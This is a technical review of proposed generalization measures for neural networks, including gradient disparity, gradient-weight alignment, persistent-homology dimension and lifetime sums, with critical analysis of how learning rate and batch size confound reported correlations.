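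Some measures of gradient agreement, when used to decide when to stop training, give a higher test error than training to the end. For AlexNet on MNIST with half the labels random, stopping by the cosine similarity between gradients gave a test error of 35.68%, compared with 25.72% for training to the end and 17.86% for stopping by cross-validation.

Forouzesh and Thiran also used disparity to compare networks. Among networks trained on 12,800 CIFAR-10 images with different batch sizes, a normalized version of disparity had a correlation of 0.893 with test error. Normalized disparity and test error both increased with batch size, although averaging over more examples should make batch gradients more alike. For very large batches, normalized disparity no longer ranked the networks by test error.

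*Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2025) later tested disparity as a stopping signal on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with poor results. Stopping after five increases in disparity consistently ended training too early, while requiring five consecutive increases usually never stopped it. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, stopping by disparity gave an average accuracy of 67.22%, with a spread of almost 14 points over three runs, compared with 73.01% when using a 10% validation set.

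### Gradient-weight alignment

Hölzl and colleagues propose comparing each example's gradient with the network's weights instead of with other gradients. The score of example i is the cosine of the angle between its negative gradient and the weights,

γᵢ = −gᵢ · w / (‖gᵢ‖ · ‖w‖).

The idea comes from a theoretical result for perfectly classifiable data, where the weights settle into a fixed direction and the negative gradients align with it. Gradient-weight alignment (GWA) combines the scores into one number:

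GWA = (average of γᵢ) / (excess kurtosis of the γᵢ + 1.2).

Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and is 0 for a Gaussian. An average score of 0.12 gives a GWA of 0.1 if the scores are Gaussian, but 0.03 if they follow a Laplace distribution, whose excess kurtosis is 3. The correction lowers GWA when a few unusual examples have extreme scores. It can fail if the scores form two clusters, because their excess kurtosis can then be as low as −2, which makes the denominator negative.

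In practice, Hölzl and colleagues use only the final layer, where the gradients have a simple formula:

1. Run a batch through the network and keep each example's input to the final layer and its predicted class probabilities.
2. Multiply that input by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label. This gives the example's gradient for the final layer.
3. Compute γᵢ with the current final-layer weights, then update the network as usual.
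4. At the end of the epoch, compute GWA from all the scores.
5. After training, select the checkpoint with the highest GWA, ignoring the first 10% of training.

On ImageNet, this added about 2.5 seconds per epoch, compared with 16 seconds for evaluating a 1% validation set. However, one can identify the maximum only after training past it.

For the final layer, the score has the same sign as −gᵢ · w. Ignoring bias terms, this product is the network's output for the labeled class minus the average of its outputs for all classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities. Every training example whose label the network predicts therefore has a score of at least zero, even if that label is random.

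Hölzl and colleagues tested GWA with a vision transformer and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, on ImageNet, CIFAR-10, and versions of CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors. Across the six CIFAR-10 settings, early stopping with GWA gave test accuracy 0.4 points higher on average than early stopping with a validation set. But the GWA runs trained on all the data, while the other runs held out 10% for validation. When both methods used the same training set, the validation set did slightly better in all eight settings, by 0.01 to 0.35 points. GWA's advantage therefore came from the extra training data, not from a better choice of when to stop.

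In some settings, the stopping time hardly mattered. ConvNeXt reached 71.25% on ImageNet when stopped using GWA and 71.23% when trained to the end. When pretrained networks were fine-tuned, alignment started high and dipped before rising, so Hölzl and colleagues changed the stopping rule to use the maximum after the dip.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, in which the network overfitted, the average norm of the per-example gradients had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with training accuracy but only 0.24 with validation accuracy. GWA had correlations of 0.56 and 0.97, respectively. Because these correlations describe changes during training on one noisy dataset, they show that the norm would have been a poor signal for when to stop training there, but not that it fails to rank finished networks.

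A separate comparison on CIFAR-10 with clean labels is more relevant to ranking. The vision transformer and ConvNeXt both generalized, but their average gradient norms changed differently over training, and ConvNeXt's had a spike of about 7,000 at epoch 12. A fixed norm threshold would therefore be hard to carry over from one architecture to the other.

Hölzl and colleagues compared whole runs by the highest average score each reached during training, without the kurtosis correction. This score correlated strongly with test accuracy for both architectures, but the networks of each architecture differed mainly in how many of their training labels were wrong. Wrong labels lower both alignment and test accuracy, so the result doesn't show that alignment can be used to choose between learning rates or batch sizes on the same data.

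When a network memorized completely random labels, its average score rose sharply and stayed high, while its validation accuracy remained at chance. GWA also rose sharply before falling again, so it can peak even when the network has learned nothing that generalizes.

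## Whether learning rate and batch size explain the correlations

Most of the evidence for topological measures comes from grids of networks that differ in learning rate and batch size. Both settings affect how widely the stored parameter vectors spread out, and both affect the generalization gap. A topological measure could therefore correlate with the gap across a grid simply because both depend on these settings, in which case it would add no information beyond the settings themselves. Tan and colleagues tested this possibility for the PH dimension and also looked for cases where it wrongly ranks networks with the same learning rate and batch size.

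### Simple baselines on the same grid

Tan and colleagues repeated the 6 × 6 grid of Dupuis and colleagues, with ten random seeds for the networks trained on house prices and MNIST and one seed for AlexNet on CIFAR-10. As baselines, they added the Euclidean norm of the final parameter vector and the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which is known before training starts. The table shows Spearman's ρ between each quantity and the gap.

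| Network and dataset | PH dimension, Euclidean | PH dimension, loss-based | Parameter norm | Learning rate / batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 7 layers, house prices | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

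On the three classification tasks, the ratio alone ranks the networks by generalization gap almost perfectly, with smaller gaps at higher ratios. This could account for the whole correlation between the Euclidean dimension and the gap on AlexNet. If the dimension had a correlation of −0.87 with the ratio and no other connection to the gap, we would expect a correlation of about (−0.87) · (−0.98) = 0.85 between dimension and gap, the same as the measured value.

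On house prices, the ratio correlates only weakly with the gap, so it can't explain the results there, although the learning rate or batch size could still matter in some other combination. The parameter norm has the strongest correlation, but with the opposite sign from the classification tasks. Someone with a new task would need test data to know which sign applies.

Tan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 for the loss-based dimension on AlexNet, which contradicts the 0.93 that Dupuis and colleagues had found. The negative correlation comes from several networks with high learning rates, which had very high dimensions but small generalization gaps. All of these networks had reached 100% training accuracy, and Tan and colleagues could not determine why such networks appeared only in their own runs.

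The loss-based ranking on AlexNet may be unstable. In a separate check, Tan and colleagues trained for 15,000 iterations after convergence and compared the dimension estimated from the first 5,000 with the one from the last 5,000. On AlexNet, the two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of 0.92 for the Euclidean dimension but 0.14 for the loss-based dimension, even though the loss-based values changed by only 2.5% on average. If the ranking changes this much across the grid too, neither the 0.93 nor the −0.31 is reliable.

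### Partial correlation

To remove the effect of the learning rate, Tan and colleagues computed partial correlations at each batch size, using the networks trained on house prices and MNIST. Each batch size has 60 networks, with ten seeds at each of six learning rates. They used regression to predict the dimension from the learning rate, did the same for the gap, and correlated the residuals (the actual values minus the predicted ones).

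Suppose networks trained with a low learning rate have an average dimension of 4 and an average gap of 6 points, and those trained with a high learning rate have an average dimension of 3 and an average gap of 4 points. A low-rate network with a dimension of 4.2 and a gap of 5.5 points has residuals, or differences from its group's averages, of +0.2 and −0.5. If the learning rate explains the whole correlation, the two residuals should be unrelated across networks.

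The table shows how many of the six batch sizes had a partial Kendall correlation that was significantly positive, not significant, or significantly negative at the 5% level.

| Network and dataset | Euclidean: positive / not significant / negative | Loss-based: positive / not significant / negative |
|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | 0 / 4 / 2 | 0 / 2 / 4 |
| 7 layers, house prices | 1 / 4 / 1 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
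| 5 layers, MNIST | 1 / 5 / 0 | 3 / 3 / 0 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 4 / 2 / 0 | 6 / 0 / 0 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the learning rate explains the correlation for the Euclidean dimension at most batch sizes, particularly the larger ones. They suggest the loss-based dimension may be the better measure because it has more significant results.

But the signs of the correlations weaken that suggestion. On house prices, seven of the eight significant Spearman correlations for the loss-based dimension are negative, some as low as −0.82. So after adjusting for the learning rate, a higher dimension goes with a smaller gap, the opposite of what the measure is supposed to indicate. Only the MNIST results have the expected sign throughout.

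Partial correlation can also fail to remove part of the learning rate's effect. If the dimension and the gap both fell and then rose as the learning rate increased, a straight-line fit could miss the pattern entirely. The partial correlation would then be high even if the learning rate fully determined both.

### The conditional independence test

A second test avoids this problem by comparing only networks with the same learning rate and batch size. It uses the conditional mutual information between the dimension X and the gap Y, given the learning rate Z:

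I(X; Y | Z) = Σ_z p(z) · Σ_{x,y} p(x, y | z) · log( p(x, y | z) / [p(x | z) · p(y | z)] ).

This is zero exactly when the dimension says nothing about the gap among networks with the same learning rate. Estimates from a few networks are rarely zero, so the test needs a comparison:

1. Compute the conditional mutual information for the 60 networks at one batch size.
2. Shuffle the gaps among the ten networks that share a learning rate, which breaks any link to the dimension but keeps the learning rate's effect on both.
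3. Compute the conditional mutual information again, and repeat with many shuffles.
4. Reject independence if the original value is extreme compared with the shuffled ones.

On each dataset, Tan and colleagues applied this test to all 24 combinations of two networks, two distances and six batch sizes. It rejected independence in 20 cases on house prices but in only 4 on MNIST. With a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one rejection in 24 cases.

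The house-price result doesn't necessarily support the PH dimension, because mutual information doesn't distinguish positive from negative relationships. Since most of the significant partial correlations on that dataset are negative, much of the dependence is probably in the wrong direction.

For the 7-layer network on MNIST, the results of the two tests seem to conflict. The loss-based dimension has a positive partial correlation at all six batch sizes, as high as 0.82, but the second test detects dependence at only two. Either the regression left some of the learning rate's effect in the residuals, or the second test was too weak to detect a real relationship.

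### What the two tests can establish

Tan and colleagues treat a p-value above 0.05 as acceptance of conditional independence, but failing to reject independence doesn't establish it, particularly with ten networks per learning rate. Even with 60 networks, an ordinary correlation test misses a true correlation of 0.2 about two times in three. The estimate of mutual information also depends on how one groups the values into ranges. If ten networks all have different dimensions and different gaps, and each value gets its own range, the estimate is log 10 however one pairs the dimensions with the gaps, so shuffling doesn't change it.

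Even if the dimension and the generalization gap were truly independent given the learning rate, their correlation would have two possible explanations. The learning rate might affect each separately, or it might change the shape of the trajectory, which then changes the gap. If the learning rate almost determines the dimension, networks trained at the same rate differ too little in dimension for the test to detect an effect of the trajectory's shape on the gap.

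Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, raise a related objection to Jiang and colleagues' version of the test, which conditions on two hyperparameters at a time. The other hyperparameters can still affect both quantities and create a dependence that isn't causal. Conditioning on all hyperparameters would remove that problem, but would also drive the mutual information to zero. In Tan and colleagues' test, it doesn't fall all the way to zero because their networks still differ in random seed. Their test therefore measures only whether the dimension predicts which of ten otherwise identical runs has the larger gap, not whether it would help an engineer choose a learning rate.

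Even with learning rate and batch size fixed, a correlation between the dimension and the generalization gap wouldn't prove causation. One random seed might lead training to a flatter region of the loss, which could change both. To show that the dimension affects the gap, an experiment would have to change the dimension while leaving everything else alone. The penalty used by Birdal and colleagues did not do this.

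### Starting from memorized random labels

Tan and colleagues also compared networks that generalize differently even though they share a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 128. They first trained networks on random labels until the networks fitted them all, then trained them on the true labels from those weights. These networks still fit the true training labels but generalize worse than networks trained from a random start. The comparison used 20 or 30 seeds per setting.

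For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, both versions of the PH dimension were higher for the networks with the bad start, as they should be. For the 5-layer network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, both were lower, so ranking networks by either version would put the worse ones ahead. The learning rate and batch size can't explain these differences, because they were the same in both groups.

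This failure matters in practice because someone comparing two training runs may not know whether they started from equally good weights. But it doesn't contradict the bounds. The bad starting weights already contain information about the training images, so the trajectory may depend more strongly on the data, and the dimension doesn't measure that dependence.

### Varying the width

In the second stress test, Tan and colleagues trained the convolutional network on CIFAR-100 at different widths. As these networks get wider, test accuracy can rise, fall, and then rise again, a pattern known as double descent. They again kept the learning rate and batch size fixed, and they used three seeds for each width.

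The Euclidean PH dimension also showed a double-descent pattern, but the generalization gap changed in only one direction over the critical range of widths. Neither version of the dimension correlated with the gap. The loss-based version varied widely between seeds at the widths where test accuracy dipped.

Test accuracy and the gap can behave so differently because some of the narrower networks do not fit the whole training set. If a wider network raises training accuracy from 60% to 90% while test accuracy falls from 40% to 38%, the gap grows from 20 to 52 points. If test accuracy then recovers to 42% and training accuracy reaches 100%, the gap still grows, to 58 points. A measure that follows test accuracy will therefore not follow the gap.

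Tan and colleagues stopped these runs after 250,000 iterations because not every width could reach 100% training accuracy, the convergence criterion in the other classification experiments. Some of the trajectories therefore come from networks that had not converged by that criterion. This makes the test less direct, but the result still shows that one can't use the PH dimension to compare widths in this setting.

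### Possible reasons for the failures

Tan and colleagues conjecture that the experiments may not meet the theorems' technical assumptions, since it is unclear which architectures and hyperparameters those assumptions allow. They also conjecture that the mutual information between the trajectory and the training data may dominate the bound, so that differences in dimension hardly matter. The second conjecture is plausible, because the lower bound on this information calculated earlier for CIFAR-10 networks already allows a gap of 83 points before the dimension contributes anything.

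They found no pattern that predicts when the PH dimension will fail. They tested only plain SGD with constant learning rates, without batch normalization or explicit regularization, and mostly on small networks. The study provides little evidence about lifetime sums and positive magnitude, which can rank the same trajectories differently.

The proven bounds don't imply a correlation, so the failures that Tan and colleagues contrast with them are evidence only against using the dimension as a predictor.

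### How much granulated coefficients control for

Andreeva and colleagues use granulated Kendall coefficients because the ordinary coefficient may not capture a causal relationship. The granulated coefficients partly solve this, since differences in learning rate can't create a correlation when only the batch size varies.

Tan and colleagues use the ratio of learning rate to batch size as a baseline. On AlexNet, its average granulated coefficient Ψ is −0.94, stronger than the 0.85 for the Euclidean PH dimension, even though the ratio measures nothing about the trained network. Its coefficient is strong because the generalization gap consistently falls as the learning rate rises and as the batch size shrinks. Any quantity that changes just as consistently with both settings will have an equally strong coefficient.

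Averaging can also hide specific failures, so Dziugaite and colleagues evaluated each measure by its worst result. They trained networks with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training set size, with ten seeds each. For each pair of combinations that differed in one setting, they checked how often a measure correctly predicted whether the gap grew or shrank, ignoring changes too small to distinguish from noise. If a measure is always right for 99 such changes and always wrong for one, its average error is 1%, but its worst-case error is 100%.

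All 24 measures tested had a worst-case error of 100%, and none used the path between the first and last weights. Measures based on weight norms did best when only the learning rate changed, which fits the strong results for the parameter norm in Tan and colleagues' grid.

This standard is demanding because a measure fails it by being wrong on a single pair of settings. It is most useful for finding where a measure fails. Applying it to topological measures would mean reporting the changes in learning rate or batch size for which their predictions are wrong, alongside the averages.

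### Measures that change when performance does not

A measure can also change substantially when generalization barely does. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, call such measures fragile. They audited weight norms, distances from the initial weights, spectral norms (how much each layer can stretch its input), classification margins, flatness and PAC-Bayesian measures, path norms (which combine the weights along every route through the network), and the parameter count. They computed all of these from trained networks, sometimes with the initial weights as well, so none describes the training trajectory.

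One example is a ResNet-50 trained on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Using SGD with momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell as the training set grew. Using Adam at the same learning rate, the path norm was around 0.1 and had no consistent trend. Test error was similar in both cases.

To quantify fragility, they compared pairs of networks whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point by computing the difference in the logarithm of each measure. The median difference for the parameter norm was 0.895, so networks with nearly equal test error typically had norms that differed by a factor of 2.4. For path norms, the factor was 2.9. Changes in training settings produced much larger differences than changes in random seed.

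In a grid of networks all trained with plain SGD, the parameter norm may mostly reflect the learning rate and batch size. Its correlation of −0.98 on AlexNet therefore probably wouldn't hold across networks trained with different optimizers.

Zhang and Louis accept that a good measure should respond to the optimizer, because the optimizer influences which function the network learns, but they argue that the measure should stay the same when the network's predictions do. They also acknowledge that stability isn't enough, since the parameter count is perfectly stable in their test but is a poor guide to generalization.

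One of Zhang and Louis's tests uses networks with suitable normalization layers, where multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change the function. They prove that adjusting the learning rate and weight decay can put the weights on a different trajectory, growing by a constant factor at every step, while the network computes the same function as in the original run.

If the weights grew by an extra 0.1% per step, the last of 5,000 stored vectors would be about 148 times as large relative to the first as it was in the original run. Euclidean lifetime sums and magnitudes would change, and the Euclidean PH dimension probably would too, because the growth distorts the trajectory's shape. Measures that use the loss-based distance would stay the same because every network would have the same losses, but they can still depend on the learning rate in other ways.

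### Theoretical limits on predicting the gap

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no bound using only the training set and the learned classifier can be close to the true error for all learning algorithms and data distributions. The result applies when the model can fit far more labelings than the data rule out.

For example, suppose a network can fit any labeling of 1,000 images, and we train it on 500 of them. The classifier could be correct on all 1,000 images. But if the labels of the other 500 are random, the same classifier is wrong on about half of them, an error of about 25% over all the images. The training set and the classifier are identical in both cases, so any estimate of the error based on them must also be identical. It will be off by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of the cases.

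This result doesn't cover estimates based on the trajectory, which contains more information than the final classifier. A second theorem allows the estimate to depend on the learning algorithm as well. It shows that if an algorithm learns certain kinds of data well, no estimate can be accurate for that algorithm on every data distribution. In one construction with 11 classes, the error is always either 0 or 10/11, and no method can estimate it to within 0.45 with probability much above one half.

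This theorem applies to trajectory measures if we fix the random seed, because the algorithm and the training set then determine the whole trajectory. The only reason it doesn't apply to the complete topological bounds is that their mutual information term also depends on the data distribution.

Both theorems are about estimating the error accurately across all distributions, so they don't rule out a measure that correctly ranks networks trained on one dataset such as CIFAR-10. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for such large models state the data distributions for which it should be tight, or make explicit assumptions about the learning algorithm. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about how far these results apply to existing bounds.

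## Results across architectures, optimizers and tasks

Tan and colleagues trained small networks with plain SGD. Researchers have also computed trajectory measures for transformers, graph networks, a language model and image generators, with several optimizers. Most of these experiments still vary the learning rate and batch size over a grid for one network at a time, so the same doubts about those two settings apply.

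### Transformers and graph networks

Andreeva and colleagues tested three vision transformers (ViT, CaiT and Swin), with 2.7 to 8.1 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also tested two graph networks, GraphSAGE and GatedGCN, on MNIST digits converted into graphs whose nodes are small patches of the image. They started from networks that had reached 100% training accuracy and ran 5,000 iterations of Adam at each of 36 combinations of learning rate and batch size. Learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ for the transformers and from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ for the graph networks, and batch sizes ranged from 8 to 256.

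The table compares the PH dimension with the lifetime sum, both computed using the loss-based distance. The averages are values of Ψ, and the last two columns give ψ for batch size alone.

| Network and dataset | PH dimension, average | Lifetime sum, average | PH dimension, batch size | Lifetime sum, batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.81 | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 0.74 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
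| CaiT, CIFAR-10 | 0.36 | 0.62 | −0.19 | 0.33 |
| CaiT, CIFAR-100 | 0.27 | 0.40 | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| Swin, CIFAR-10 | 0.19 | 0.77 | −0.57 | 0.58 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.11 | 0.58 | −0.47 | 0.47 |
| GraphSAGE, MNIST | −0.27 | 0.70 | −0.26 | 0.74 |
| GatedGCN, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.97 |

The lifetime sum has the higher average in every row. On the transformers, this advantage comes almost entirely from the coefficients for batch size. When only the learning rate varies, the two measures' coefficients differ by at most 0.02 in all six transformer settings. For ViT on CIFAR-10, they are 0.93 for the PH dimension and 0.95 for the lifetime sum.

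In five of the six transformer rows, the two batch-size coefficients are equal and opposite to within 0.01. We would see this if, at every learning rate, one measure rose steadily with batch size and the other fell steadily. Neither measure would then add anything to batch size alone, which would have the same coefficient up to sign. The averages don't prove this, because different orderings can have the same average. A coefficient for batch size alone would help check it, but Andreeva and colleagues do not report one for batch size, learning rate or their ratio.

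They compare the topological measures with only one non-topological measure, gradient variance, for ViT on CIFAR-10. It performed about as well as the lifetime sum and positive magnitude. They suggest that all three capture similar aspects of the geometry around a minimum, and say that they aim to show the importance of the trajectory's topology, not to outperform gradient variance. But gradient variance doesn't use topology or require storing 5,000 networks, so this comparison gives no evidence that the topological part is needed.

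Starting from trained networks also affects what the correlations mean. Larger steps should lengthen the spanning tree, so the lifetime sum's coefficient of 0.95 for learning rate suggests that the generalization gap grew with the learning rate. In their classification experiments, Tan and colleagues trained each network from a random start and found that the gap shrank as the ratio of learning rate to batch size grew. The results may differ because a high learning rate helps a new network find a good minimum but pushes a trained network out of one. If so, the lifetime sum may mostly measure how much the extra training disturbed the network.

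### Sensitivity to the distance and the definition of the gap

For ViT on CIFAR-10, the lifetime sum's average falls from 0.81 with the loss-based distance to 0.32 with the Euclidean distance, because its batch-size coefficient drops to −0.31. For CaiT, however, the Euclidean distance gives the lifetime sum a higher average on both datasets (0.64 and 0.53).

Andreeva and colleagues write that the loss-based distances also do better on the graph networks, where they did not need random projections. For the lifetime sum, this depends on the coefficient:

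| Network | Ψ, Euclidean | Ψ, loss-based | τ, Euclidean | τ, loss-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| GatedGCN | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The sign of Ψ can depend on the choice of distance. For GraphSAGE, the PH dimension has a Ψ of 0.56 with the Euclidean distance and −0.27 with the loss-based distance.

Their theorem matches the experiment most closely when the 0–1 loss defines the distance, because they measure the generalization gap in accuracy. With this distance, the lifetime sum has a Ψ of 0.81 for ViT on CIFAR-10, 0.66 for GraphSAGE and 0.82 for GatedGCN. The lifetime sum works about as well with this distance as with the cross-entropy one.

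Positive magnitude stayed almost constant near 1 on the graph networks at a scale of 0.01, so this scale was too small. With the loss-based distance, its Ψ for GraphSAGE was 0.17 at a scale of 0.01 and 0.53 at a scale of √n.

The definition of the generalization gap matters less. For ViT on CIFAR-10, Andreeva and colleagues replaced the worst-case gap with the gap at the last iteration. The lifetime sum and positive magnitude then did slightly worse, especially at high learning rates. The PH dimension's Ψ improved from 0.20 to 0.36, although their main table gives 0.13 instead of 0.20.

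### Changing the optimizer

Andreeva and colleagues repeated the ViT experiment on CIFAR-10 with SGD and RMSProp, using a new range of learning rates for each. They report that the optimizer had little effect on the correlations of their new measures. The loss-based PH dimension, however, had high granulated coefficients with SGD.

They suggest that the PH dimension performs poorly because it scales badly to larger, more modern networks. But the SGD and Adam runs used the same transformer and dataset, so network size can't explain the difference between them. Since the earlier favourable studies relied mainly on SGD, the optimizer may matter more than the architecture.

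Each grid contains only one optimizer, so the experiment shows that the correlations recur with other optimizers, but not that a measure can predict whether a network trained with Adam will generalize better than one trained with SGD.

### Two small networks, two different winners

*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* compares the topological measures with its sharpness dimension. The first tests use fully connected networks on MNIST, trained with plain SGD at 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The paper computes the PH dimension both from the last 5,000 iterations of training (backward) and from 5,000 extra iterations simulated after training ends (forward).

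On a 3-layer network with 12,960 parameters, neither the Euclidean nor the loss-based PH dimension tracked the generalization gap, and lifetime sums had only a weak positive correlation with it. The largest stretching rate alone had a weak negative correlation. The sharpness dimension tracked the gap best, especially when computed from the full set of curvatures instead of an approximation.

On a 5-layer network with 278,800 parameters, the backward PH dimension had the highest Ψ, closely followed by the sharpness dimension. Forward lifetime sums had similar values. The sharpness dimension had the highest τ.

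The ranking of the measures therefore changed between two networks of the same type, trained with the same optimizer on the same dataset. The paper suggests that topological measures may fail at the edge of stability, which could explain the 3-layer result but not why the backward PH dimension did so well on the 5-layer network.

The sharpness dimension's advantage in τ on the larger network comes from pairs of runs that differ in both settings. The order within each of these pairs may simply follow the more influential setting. The learning rate would be a natural baseline here too, because it appears in the formula for the sharpness dimension.

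### Grokking

Grokking is an often sudden improvement in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* studies it with addition modulo 97, where the network receives two integers from 0 to 96 and must predict the remainder when their sum is divided by 97. The training set contains 40% of the 9,409 possible pairs. The main experiments train a 2-layer network with 32 hidden units for 20,000 epochs, using SGD with momentum and weight decay, and compute each measure at 100 evenly spaced checkpoints.

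The sharpness dimension correlated with the generalization gap about as well as, or better than, the lifetime sum, the trace of the Hessian and the largest curvature. The trace and the largest curvature did worse in one configuration, and the lifetime sum was more consistent than either.

These correlations are computed over time within single runs, so they don't test whether a measure can predict which of several trained networks generalizes better. Once training accuracy reaches 100%, the generalization gap equals the test error and falls as the network groks. Any quantity that falls steadily during training would then correlate with the gap, including the number of epochs left.

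In a further run with a 3-layer network, the sharpness dimension rose while test accuracy improved slowly, fell sharply when test accuracy jumped, and rose again after test accuracy reached 100%. The other measures fell steadily throughout. The paper takes the sharp fall as evidence that the sharpness dimension reflects the transition. But both rises count against using it as a predictor, because the first happened while the generalization gap was shrinking and the second when almost no gap was left.

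### GPT-2

The largest network in the paper is GPT-2, trained from scratch on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. For SGD with and without momentum, the grid again has 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size. For AdamW, it has 36 combinations, from four learning rates, three batch sizes and three weight decay strengths. The paper measures the gap in both the training loss and the 0–1 loss.

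The sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlation with the generalization gap across the three optimizers. The PH dimension and lifetime sums were useful in some settings but less consistent. Classical sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, was unreliable. With AdamW, it had a strong negative correlation with the gap, so networks at sharper minima tended to have smaller gaps.

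The measures differed most clearly with AdamW. The formula for the sharpness dimension doesn't strictly apply to that optimizer, so the theorem can't explain why the measure did well there.

How the sharpness dimension is estimated also matters. On the 5-layer MNIST network, the version based on a histogram of curvatures did best. On GPT-2, two versions based on a smooth curve were the most consistent. Someone with a new network would have to choose a version without knowing which will work best.

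### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise, which it learns to do by predicting the noise added to real images. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* measures the generalization gap as the difference between the model's prediction errors on test and training images.

The paper splits the network's error into three parts: how well it fits the training images, this generalization gap, and a term that depends on the training sample and the noise process but not on the network. The gap doesn't measure image quality. An untrained network denoises training images and new images equally badly, so its gap is close to zero even though it generates nothing useful.

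The first experiment tests a gradient bound for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, with Gaussian noise of variance 2η/β in every step. A larger β means less noise. The bound suggests comparing the gap with

√( ηβ · ⟨‖g‖²⟩ / n ),

where ⟨‖g‖²⟩ is the average squared gradient norm over all iterations. The data are points in four dimensions from a mixture of nine Gaussians. The plots cover several learning rates and training set sizes, with ten random seeds, although the text also gives a fixed size of 8,192 examples. The measure was larger than the gap but correlated well with it, especially for large β.

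Part of this correlation may come from quantities known before training. With the same gradients, four times as many examples would halve the measure, and more data usually reduces the gap as well. Reporting the correlation for √(ηβ/n) alone would help show how much the gradient norms add.

To extend the measure to Adam, the paper treats the randomness of the batches as if it were Langevin noise:

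1. The error of a batch gradient has a variance of order 1/b, where b is the batch size.
2. A step multiplies this error by η, so the noise in each step has a variance of order η²/b.
3. Setting this equal to 2η/β, and ignoring constants, gives β = b/η.
4. The factor ηβ then becomes b, so the measure is b · ⟨‖g‖²⟩, averaged over the last 200 gradients.

The heuristic comes from plain SGD, whereas Adam rescales the steps, but the measure still has a simple interpretation. For small batches of size b, the expected squared norm is about ‖ḡ‖² + tr Σ / b, where ḡ is the mean gradient, so the measure is about b · ‖ḡ‖² + tr Σ. Close to a minimum, where ḡ is small, the direct effect of the batch size cancels out and the measure is about tr Σ, the total variance of the per-example gradients.

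The paper tested this measure, along with the lifetime sum and positive magnitude, on image datasets of butterflies and flowers, using Adam with different learning rates and batch sizes. All three measures correlated strongly with the gap, though positive magnitude did slightly worse at a scale of 0.01 than at √n.

On MNIST, which has more images, the results were less clear. The gradient measure correlated strongly with the gap in most settings and positive magnitude correlated reasonably well, but results for the lifetime sum were more mixed. The paper suggests that some models had not trained for long enough, since the correlations appeared to depend on the training loss. Such a dependence would limit the measures' use for large image generators, because training many of them to convergence is expensive.

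The lifetime sum and the gradient measure also behaved very similarly. In Andreeva and colleagues' ViT results, a gradient statistic likewise performed much like a topological measure. Both settings used Adam, so the length of the trajectory doesn't follow directly from the gradient norms. The measures likely behave similarly because noisier gradients make the parameters wander more, which lengthens the spanning tree.

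### Topology of the weights

Two papers from November 2026 also connect topology with training, but neither tests whether the shape of a trajectory predicts the generalization gap. *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (Gogulapati, 2026) treats each neuron's incoming weights as a point and computes the persistent homology of the resulting point cloud. The experiment has 15 training runs of one network on Fashion-MNIST, with correct labels, fixed random labels, or random labels that change every epoch.

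A classifier then predicted the type of labels from the first five epochs. Its accuracy was 60.0% with topological features, 66.7% with conventional ones such as loss and gradient norm, and 60.0% with both. The difference is one network out of 15, which is too small to show which kind of feature is better, but adding topological features to the conventional ones brought no improvement in this experiment.

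Cao (2026) claims validation on more than 80 architectures in *Emergent Low-Dimensional Topological Dynamics Dictate Generalization and Escape Mechanics*. But the performance tables cover only three models, and they compare optimizers without correlating any topological measure with the generalization gap.

### Ranking runs and comparing architectures

The experiments differ in which settings vary within a single ranking and which change only from one ranking to the next.

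| Experiment | Varies within a ranking | Changes between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers and graph networks | Learning rate, batch size | Architecture, dataset; optimizer for ViT |
| Fully connected networks on MNIST | Learning rate, batch size | Depth and width |
| Grokking | Training time | Learning rate, weight decay, seed, depth |
| GPT-2 | Learning rate, batch size; weight decay with AdamW | Optimizer |
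| Diffusion models, Langevin dynamics | Learning rate, training set size | Noise level |
| Diffusion models, Adam | Learning rate, batch size | Dataset |

None of these experiments ranks networks of different architectures against each other. The lifetime sum could have a perfect coefficient within each architecture and still rank networks incorrectly across architectures. For example, if it were between 1 and 2 for every ViT and between 5 and 6 for every Swin, it would predict a larger gap for every Swin than for every ViT, whatever their real gaps were.

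Comparing different architectures makes little sense with Euclidean distances, because their parameter spaces differ. The loss-based distance is more suitable, since it compares only losses. Andreeva and colleagues have 36 runs for each of three transformers on CIFAR-10, so pooling these runs would give a first test.

The closest existing tests vary the size of one type of network rather than comparing different types, such as a convolutional network and a transformer. Şimşekli and colleagues' tail index tracked the generalization gap across depths, and Wang and Mao's gradient bound tracked it across widths, but the PH dimension failed to track it when Tan and colleagues varied the width.

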